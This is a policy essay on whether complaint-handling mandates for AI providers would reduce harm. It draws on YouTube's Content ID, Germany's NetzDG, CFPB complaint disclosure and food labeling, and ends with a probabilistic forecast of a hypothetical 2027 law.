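YouTube's Content ID compares each uploaded video with reference files from copyright owners. The owner decides in advance whether YouTube will block a matching video, mute it, report its viewing figures to the owner, or run advertisements on it and pay the owner from the revenue.

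A lawsuit is the obvious explanation for this investment. Viacom, a media company, sued YouTube and its owner, Google, for $1 billion in March 2007, and YouTube released the first version of the system that October. *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?* (Needle, 2007) reports that Google described the system as going "above and beyond our legal responsibilities". Matthew Sag's *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) says the Viacom case appears to have spurred the system's development. It also reports that the law professor Justin Hughes thinks the motive may have been targeted advertising. If YouTube chose advertisements by tracking who watched what, it could hardly deny knowing what was in the videos.

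Internet News' *YouTube's Miss Might Be Google's Loss* reported that YouTube had promised such a tool by the end of 2006 and missed the deadline, so the Viacom suit cannot have been the original reason for building it. An analyst quoted there said that YouTube's agreements with media companies depended on the promise. Google had also warned investors in November 2006 that buying YouTube could lead to lawsuits. YouTube therefore seems to have acted because media companies could sue it and withhold the music and programs it wanted. Few people who complain to an AI provider can sue it or withhold something it wants.

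Google told Congress in 2014 that Content ID had cost $60 million. By 2018 the figure was more than $100 million, including staff and computing, according to Google's *Protecting what we love about the internet*. But the system had also brought copyright owners over $3 billion from advertisements on other people's videos, which gave them a reason to leave those videos up and gave YouTube more videos to show.

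Most complainants never got access to YouTube's Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that 4,564 copyright owners used Content ID to make 2.2 billion claims that year, while 308,556 people filed about 3 million through the public form. An AI provider with similar incentives might build good filters for song lyrics and film characters long before it built any for private individuals.

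Prevention can also lead to removing too much. Sag describes how a music company made a claim on an hour-long video of a purring cat, and how another automated system cut off a live broadcast of a science fiction awards ceremony for showing clips the organizers had permission to use.

### Why small companies could not follow

A filter costs about the same to set up whether it checks a thousand files or a million, so the cost is a bigger burden for small companies. None of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed thought they could match Google's spending. The main alternative was to license a filter from Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings by their sound. One medium-sized file host paid $10,000 to $12,000 a month in 2011, and another service estimated its cost at $25,000 a month, not counting the work of connecting the filter to its own systems.

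Urban and colleagues describe a music site they call SoundLocker, relying mostly on its chief executive's account. Musicians used the site to distribute their own songs, but some users uploaded other people's. The US record industry's trade association sent notices to the site and to Google, and in 2011 Google suspended the advertising account that provided the site's income. SoundLocker asked the association what it wanted, and in early 2012 installed Audible Magic, which cost a third of its advertising revenue.

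SoundLocker dropped the filter in mid-2013 to save money. Within about two months, the association was sending Google tens of thousands of removal requests for pages on the site. The chief executive said almost all of the requests were inaccurate. Google closed the advertising account again, with $400,000 still in it, and did not restore it even after SoundLocker reinstalled the filter at a steep discount. The site later dropped the filter again and operated at a fraction of its former size.

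A mandate could therefore drive small AI providers out of business without making them safer. Large companies might welcome it. One music service predicted that companies with filters would "start to close the gate behind them" by supporting rules their smaller rivals could not afford.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting small firms, as the EU does from some of its platform rules. But small "nudify" services cause some of the worst harm, and an exemption based only on size would protect them too. Sharing the cost is more promising. Many small AI apps use a large developer's model, and the developer can include a filter at little extra cost per customer. But many apps would then depend on the same filter and be exposed to the same mistakes.

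### Moderator hiring in Germany

Germany's NetzDG provides the clearest case of a company hiring staff around the time a complaint law was introduced. Facebook's reviewers in Germany worked mainly for contractors.

| Date | Reviewers in Germany |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | At least 100, after public criticism of racist posts |
| August 2017 | 500 more announced for Essen, and an eventual 700 for Berlin |
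| End of 2017 (planned) | More than 1,200 |
| Second half of 2018 | About 2,000 |

The figures come from Fortune (2016), DW, the Associated Press and Raab (2019), in *Social networks publish their second transparency reports*.

The first hiring came before Parliament passed the law in June 2017, so public criticism alone had prompted it. Facebook was also expanding its review staff worldwide, and in May 2017 it announced an increase from 4,500 reviewers to 7,500. Even so, 1,200 people would have been 16% of that total, in a country with under 2% of Facebook's users. Some of them may have reviewed posts from elsewhere, but the law is probably a large part of why so many reviewers worked there.

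Only 63 people worked on NetzDG complaints in the second half of 2018, and they also had other duties. Nearly all the new reviewers enforced Facebook's own rules. This is good evidence that a law with large fines can lead a company to spend on much more than handling complaints. It is weaker evidence about prevention, because more reviewers at an AI provider would not change what its model produces unless engineers used their findings.

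### When measured work displaces unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard theory of this problem in 1991. In their model, an employee divides limited effort between two tasks, but the employer can measure only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the employee neglects the other, because time spent on it means a smaller bonus. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary.

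A regulator enforcing a complaint mandate can count replies and check deadlines more easily than it can measure the harm a provider prevents. If a provider moved three of its ten prevention engineers to a complaint system before a deadline, the other seven would have to become 43% more productive to prevent as much harm as before. Sag quotes a related warning from Facebook to the US Copyright Office that a legal duty to take particular measures would make the company less willing to experiment with others. Facebook had an obvious interest in avoiding such a duty.

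Under the same theory, rewarding the measured task increases both tasks if doing one makes the other easier. Engineers can use complaints to find prompts that get past a filter and to train a better one. A company can also hire more people, as Facebook did in Germany, instead of moving existing staff. Displacement is most likely just before a deadline, when experienced safety engineers are hard to hire, and in companies where complaint staff and engineers rarely talk to each other.

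Nobody appears to have measured whether complaint duties have displaced safety work at an AI provider. Regulators could reduce that risk by testing models directly, which would make prevention easier to measure, and by penalizing late replies much less than persistent harm.

### When the law rewards companies for not looking

If a company is liable only for harm it knows about, searching for problems can increase its legal risk. Two early US cases illustrate this. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared in its forums, was not liable for a defamatory item it didn't know about. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards.

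The same fear discourages companies from publishing data. One service told Urban and colleagues that it issued no report on copyright notices partly because a report would increase its risk of a lawsuit. An AI provider has similar reasons for caution. If it tests its model and finds that 2% of answers about a local politician invent a conviction, the results could later be used as evidence that it knew about the false answers.

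Legislators have answered this argument for platforms by protecting voluntary checks. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 largely to reverse the Prodigy ruling. Section 512 of the copyright act does not make a service's protection depend on monitoring its users, and Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform keep its exemption when it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. A record company argued that Veoh, a video site that owned filtering software, should have used the software to block every new copy of a reported song. In 2013, three years after Veoh went bankrupt, a US appeals court applied the copyright rule and refused to impose that duty.

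AI providers probably can't rely on these protections for answers that courts treat as the company's own words. A new law could protect their tests the way US environmental policy protects companies' own audits. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives much of the penalty when a company finds a violation itself, reports it promptly and corrects it. An AI provider could receive similar protection if it fixed the fault within a set time. The main objection is that victims might lose the best evidence for their lawsuits, so the protection might have to cover only fines from the regulator.

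A complaint mandate also makes it harder for a provider to stay ignorant, but only of faults that somebody reports.

### What happened when complaints and quality became public

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began publishing mortgage complaints in 2013, with the name of each bank. *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (Dou and Roh, 2021) found that mortgage applications then fell more at banks with more complaints in the local market. The effect was stronger where customers were more financially sophisticated, where lenders competed more, and where the complaints were more severe. Unusually high complaint levels also returned to normal faster after publication began. Banks may have treated customers better, although a bank with fewer applicants would also receive fewer complaints.

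Banks changed their lending too. Mazur (2022) found that banks with more complaints raised their mortgage approval rates relative to others in the same county, especially in communities that banks had served poorly. The increase was larger at banks under closer regulatory scrutiny, so publicity seems to work better when a regulator is active. Rival banks also approved more mortgages in markets with many published complaints, according to a study described in Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*. More approvals don't necessarily mean better treatment of borrowers, but all three studies found changes after publication. These changes fit the earlier finding that no known enforcement action came from the database as a whole, because customers and competitors could respond to the complaints without one.

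Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, after a television report showed filthy kitchens. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose after the change, that customers became more responsive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. But in 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader traced the fall in admissions to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures, and found no clear effect of the grades on illness. The grades changed what inspectors recorded and may have changed how restaurants cleaned, but there is only weak evidence that they made people healthier.

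Food labels give better evidence that companies changed the product itself. A 2019 meta-analysis by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that labeling reduced artificial trans fat in products by about 64% and salt by about 9%, with no clear change in calories or saturated fat. A manufacturer could remove trans fat from a biscuit without most customers noticing, and then list zero trans fat on the label. Lawsuits and local bans pushed manufacturers in the same direction, so labels probably did not cause all of the change.

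| | Bank complaints | Restaurant grades | Food labels | Typical AI complaint form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the result | Anyone | Anyone at the door | Any shopper | The provider, and sometimes the complainant |
| Can customers compare companies? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who checks the information | The bank and the bureau | A public inspector | The manufacturer, under a legal definition | The provider |

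Without checks, competitors could easily manipulate a public complaint database. The bureau withholds a complaint if the bank can't confirm that the person is a customer, and it merges duplicates, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* (2020). National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Releases Federal Consumer Financial Complaint Data* reports that the entries also show whether the company responded on time and whether the customer disputed the response.

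Even with usage figures, a similar database for AI providers would work only for harms that customers want to avoid. Mortgage applicants want to avoid banks that mistreat borrowers, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate might choose a provider because it has many complaints about such images.

### Which AI risks a complaint can reveal

For a complaint to reveal a risk, somebody has to notice the problem, connect it to a provider and want it to stop.

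| Risk | Who could notice it | What complaints would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, or refusal of harmless requests | Ordinary users | Most widespread faults, quickly |
| False claims about a person | That person, or a reader who knows the facts | Some cases, often late |
| Sexual images of a real person | The person shown, once the image circulates | Some cases, after the harm |
| Lower ratings for job applicants with foreign names | Someone who compares many results | Very little |
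| Help with making a biological weapon | A user who wants the help | Almost nothing |
| Ability to break into computer systems | Expert testers, or attackers | Almost nothing before an attack |

An applicant whom an AI system ranks too low sees only a rejection, and cannot tell from that one result whether the system is biased. A researcher can find the bias by submitting the same application hundreds of times under different names.

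Dangerous capabilities require a different kind of test, usually before release. Specialists might give 100 people without laboratory training a harmless task that uses the same skills as making a dangerous virus. Half can use the model, and half only ordinary web searches. If 30 of the 50 people with the model succeed, compared with 15 of the others, the model has doubled the success rate. The provider has learned that it may need stronger safeguards, even though nobody in the experiment has been harmed or has anything to complain about.

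*N* in the prevention formula is close to zero for these risks until a disaster happens. Complaints therefore give a provider almost no financial reason to pay for expert testing, however much each complaint costs. A law can require the tests directly, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models.

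## A worked forecast for a new mandate

Suppose a country of 50 million people, outside the EU and China, passes a law for large AI providers that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that offers a chatbot and an image generator must put a complaint form in the product, answer every complaint within 48 hours, publish its complaint totals each December and mark every image it generates. The regulator can fine a provider for breaking any of these rules. The law does not require the answers to be right or the provider to change its model.

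The table gives forecasts for one large provider as of 31 December 2027. All the probabilities are the author's judgment, adjusted from the closest past results. Large providers already do some of what the law requires, so the law's forecast effect is the difference between the last two columns.

| Level | Outcome at the end of 2027 | Closest past result | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
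| 1 | The form is in the product and the first totals are public | 15 of 16 services had a reporting route by the Take It Down deadline | 20% | 92% |
| 2 | At least 90% of complaints get some answer within 48 hours | German networks answered most complaints within 24 hours | 5% | 85% |
| 2 | The provider stops the reported output in at least half of clearly valid cases | X removed 25 of 25 images through one form and 0 of 25 through another | 10% | 25% |
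| 2 | At least 95% of images saved from the product have a mark | 8 of 10 companies with their own models marked images in 2025 | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | The harmful share of outputs is at least 10% lower than it would have been without the law | Hateful language on Twitter fell by 5% to 10% in Germany | 0%, by definition | 15% |
| 4 | Spending on prevention is at least 10% higher than it would have been without the law | 9 of 29 services automated or filtered under copyright law | 0%, by definition | 12% |

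### The form, the answers and the marks

For 15 successes in 16, the formula (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) gives 89%. A large AI provider should do better, because it may have little to build. OpenAI, for example, already lets users flag items inside ChatGPT. That raises the estimate for the form to about 97%. For the totals, 95% is reasonable because the three large networks in Germany all published their first NetzDG reports, although Facebook's was incomplete. Multiplying the two estimates gives 92%.

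A form inside the product still leaves out people who don't use the product. They have to search the web for another way to complain. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, which found that ads for paid services can push platforms' forms down the search results.

OpenAI answered one of 20 complaints in two weeks when CCDH tested it. A fine for late answers would change that, since a template reply takes almost no effort. The remaining 15% allows for a badly managed launch or a flood of AI-written complaints.

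For marking, the formula converts 8 in 10 to an estimate of 75%. The EU's marking duty has since taken effect, and InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that the main vendors responded by adding watermarks and signed metadata. A provider that marks images for Europe will probably mark them elsewhere too, which raises the estimate to 82% even without the new law. The threat of a fine raises it a little more, but only to 90%, because some systems in the 2025 study of 50 generators marked only part of their output.

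### Action on valid complaints

The audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues found two nearly opposite results. The new law is closer to the form that X ignored, because it fines providers for late replies but not for wrong ones. But it also brings a regulator's attention, and courts have begun to treat AI answers as the provider's own words. The forecast of a 25% chance that the complaint desk works accounts for both the limits of the fine and these added pressures.

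If it works, assume that the provider stops the reported output in 80% of valid cases. That is lower than X's 100% for copyright because a model's answers vary and reviewers can't always reproduce the fault. If the desk doesn't work, assume 10%. The expected share is then

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275

or about 28%. That average is a poor guide to what an auditor would find, which is more likely to be near 10% or near 80%.

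### Harmful output and safety spending

The forecast for level 3 starts from a 7% fall, near the middle of the German range. The estimate is then halved because some of the fall in Germany may have come from users toning down their own posts for fear of penalties, which doesn't apply to a model. It is halved again because most harmful answers never lead to a complaint and this law doesn't require a fix. Finally, it is doubled because one fix to a model can prevent thousands of outputs, while a takedown removes only one post.

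7% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.5%

The 80% range runs from a 2% rise to a 15% fall. A rise is possible if the provider moves engineers from its filters to the complaint desk.

The Grok case gives little reason to raise the forecast. After two rounds of restrictions and far more pressure than a routine complaint law creates, Grok still produced sexualized images of real people in about 3% of the image conversations that Fontana and colleagues sampled.

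Harmful output may still fall a good deal for other reasons. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots handled self-harm conversations much better in 2025 than in 2024, with no mandate of this kind. A new feature can also push the rate up, as Grok's image editor did. The chance that the harmful share falls by at least 10% for any reason is about 65% with the law and 62% without it. A regulator who only compared 2027 with 2026 would probably see an improvement and credit the law.

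Spending on complaint handling will almost certainly rise. For spending on prevention, the formula gives a 32% chance of an increase, based on 9 services in 29. Some of those nine only automated their complaint handling, which prevents nothing, so the estimate should be halved. It should be halved again because the services adopted these measures over several years, often under the threat of lawsuits. It should then be raised by half, to 12%, because a large provider can afford filters more easily and Facebook hired far more reviewers in Germany than its NetzDG complaints required. There is also about a 10% chance that spending on prevention falls by at least 10% because complaints absorb the staff. Outsiders would struggle to confirm either outcome unless the provider published separate budgets for complaint handling and prevention.

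### One change to the law at a time

Each row below adds one feature to the basic law. Wrongful blocking means the provider blocks at least 10% more lawful requests than it would without any law. These figures are also the author's judgment.

| Version of the law | Acts on half of valid complaints (level 2) | Harm 10% lower (level 3) | Prevention spending 10% higher (level 4) | More wrongful blocking | What else gets worse |
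|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic law | 25% | 15% | 12% | 20% | – |
| Unannounced audit tests | 45% | 20% | 16% | 22% | Providers learn to spot test accounts |
| Penalty for ignored complaints | 60% | 20% | 17% | 45% | People can silence others more easily |
| Penalty for false complaints | 25% | 14% | 12% | 17% | Some victims stay silent |
| Appeal for people wrongly blocked | 23% | 14% | 12% | 14% | Disputes take up reviewers' time |
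| Duty to fix patterns | 35% | 30% | 28% | 35% | Compliance is slow and hard to check |
| Publication of complaints | 32% | 18% | 16% | 23% | Private details and false accusations can spread |

The forecast for level 1 is already 92%, and none of these features changes it much. Audit tests also raise the forecast for marking from 90% to 96%, because a regulator can generate images and check the files in an afternoon.

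Audit tests matter most at level 2, where the basic law leaves the regulator dependent on the company's own totals. The tests need legal protection and should include invalid complaints. Fontana and colleagues spread their data collection over ten accounts because X might have limited or blocked a single one. A provider that recognizes the regulator's accounts can also send their complaints to its best reviewers.

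**A penalty for ignored complaints** has the largest effect at level 2, but only if companies expect to pay it. PPC Land (2026) reports that Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year. Suppose that one person in a hundred whose valid complaint a provider ignores goes to the regulator, and that the regulator imposes the Take It Down Act's maximum penalty in 1.3% of those cases. The expected cost of ignoring a valid complaint is then

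0.01 × 0.013 × $53,088 = $6.90

In the earlier example, where one complaint in ten was valid, review became cheaper than inaction only when that cost exceeded about $20. The $6.90 figure is an overestimate, since most of the regulator's actions would not end in a maximum fine. The 60% forecast assumes that the new regulator is noticeably more active than this.

The same penalty increases wrongful blocking the most. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the Take It Down Act's combination of a short deadline, large fines and immunity encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She is particularly worried about complaints against trans people, sex workers and political speech. An AI provider under similar pressure could block a person's name, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood's.

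A penalty for false complaints would probably change little. US copyright law has had one since 1998, and people who send false notices rarely have to pay damages. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself and doesn't know the law may take a warning about the penalty more seriously than a professional reputation manager would.

Appeals reduce wrongful blocking but let more harmful content through. The dispute body in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory test had both effects. The benefit should be smaller for a chatbot because, although a novelist can appeal when it refuses to write a battle scene, nobody appeals when it leaves a true fact about a third person out of an answer.

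**A duty to fix patterns** does the most for levels 3 and 4, because fixing a pattern is a form of prevention. Its value depends on how broadly the law defines a pattern. Fontana and colleagues sorted the sexualized Grok conversations by what the user asked for. About 42% involved removing clothes or adding nudity, 54% a sexualized outfit, 28% a costume swap and 20% a change of pose or camera angle. Many conversations fell into more than one group. A provider that blocked every request to undress someone would have left about 58% of these conversations untouched. Users also made a series of small edits, so a filter that checks each request separately can miss the combined result.

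A rule against "sexualized edits of a real person" would cover far more of them, but it would also apply to a swimwear shop editing its own catalog. This is why wrongful blocking rises to 35%.

Publishing complaints should help with faults that customers want to avoid, such as false or useless answers, but publishing complaints that a generator makes fake nudes could advertise it to people who want such images.

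Adding up the gains from several rows would overstate their joint effect, because the effects of some features overlap. Other features depend on each other. For example, a penalty for ignoring complaints achieves little without proof that the provider ignored one, which audit tests supply.

### Observations that should change the forecast

| Observation | Status on 5 December 2026 | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
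|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first risk report and audit under the DSA | Duties begin around the end of the month | They cover private chats and show an audited fall in harm | They cover only search, or describe risks without measuring any reduction |
| Tests of marking after 2 December | Nobody appears to have published one | All ten companies with their own models mark images | Seven or fewer do |
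| First penalty under the Take It Down Act | None announced | A large platform pays for ignoring valid requests | No penalty by 19 May 2027, or only penalties for missing forms |
| Repeat of CCDH's 20 complaints | No date | OpenAI acts on ten or more | OpenAI acts on three or fewer |
| Repeat of the Grok sample | No date | The share falls clearly below 3% | It stays at 3% or rises |

OpenAI will probably publish its audit and risk report too late for this forecast. The Digital Services Act gives a company up to three months after receiving its yearly audit to publish both. If the first audit takes the full year, the public may not see either document until spring 2028.

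It is still unclear whether OpenAI has to assess private chats, so the scope of the documents will matter as much as their findings. If the report includes private chats and an auditor confirms that harmful answers have become rarer, the level 3 estimate should rise from 15% to about 20%. If the report resembles Meta's reporting on scam advertisements, which described the same risk year after year, the estimate should fall to about 12%. OpenAI must also set up a compliance department separate from its other operations, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, but hiring for that department would not by itself be evidence of more prevention.

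Tests of whether providers mark their output could come at any time. If all ten of ten companies with their own models did so, the forecast for a large provider would rise from 90% to about 94%. If only seven did, it would fall to about 80%. For smaller apps, the baseline is 2025, when 19 of 50 systems had a hidden mark. If a repeat found 30 of 50, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. Testers should also check whether marks survive cropping and screenshots, because the EU's code leaves room for weak compliance. WITNESS (2026), which helped draft the code, warns that optional safeguards make the rules "easier to sign than to enforce".

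The Take It Down Act has already led to the seizure of some web domains, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by NCOSE, a US campaign group. A seizure takes a site offline, but it is not a fine on a platform for missing the 48-hour limit. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, X in particular, to face few consequences, so a fine on X for ignoring valid requests would be the most informative result. It would raise the estimate for a penalty on ignored complaints from 60% to perhaps 70%. A fine on an obscure "nudify" site that never built a form would show only that the agency enforces level 1.

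The FTC (2026) also suggests that platforms number each removal request and send status updates. This would make it much easier for victims and researchers to follow requests to their outcome.

Repeats of earlier audits would provide the quickest evidence on level 2. Suppose that a provider with a working complaint desk would pass a 20-complaint audit 80% of the time, and that a provider without one would pass 10% of the time. A pass would raise the 25% forecast to

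(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 73%

and a failure would lower it to 7%. For this purpose, the audit has to try the reported prompts again and not just count replies.

Level 3 needs a measurement from before the law starts. In August 2025, CCDH classed as dangerous more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers (Euronews, 2025). With samples that large, a drop of ten percentage points would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But OpenAI has replaced its models since then, so a researcher judging the new law should rerun the prompts in December 2026 and again a year later.

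A repeat of the Grok study has to include the same human check. The software flagged 2,643 conversations, and the researcher who reviewed them confirmed 1,526. A second team that relied on software alone might report a rate of 5.3% and conclude that the problem had grown from 3%, even though only the method had changed.

The provider's own complaint total, due in December 2027, should barely change the forecast, because such totals reveal little about conduct. In figures from Trujillo and colleagues, Pinterest recorded about two moderation decisions per monthly user in the EU, while X recorded about one for every 300. That gap of nearly 600 to one is far more likely to reflect differences in automation and counting than in how much harm each company prevented.
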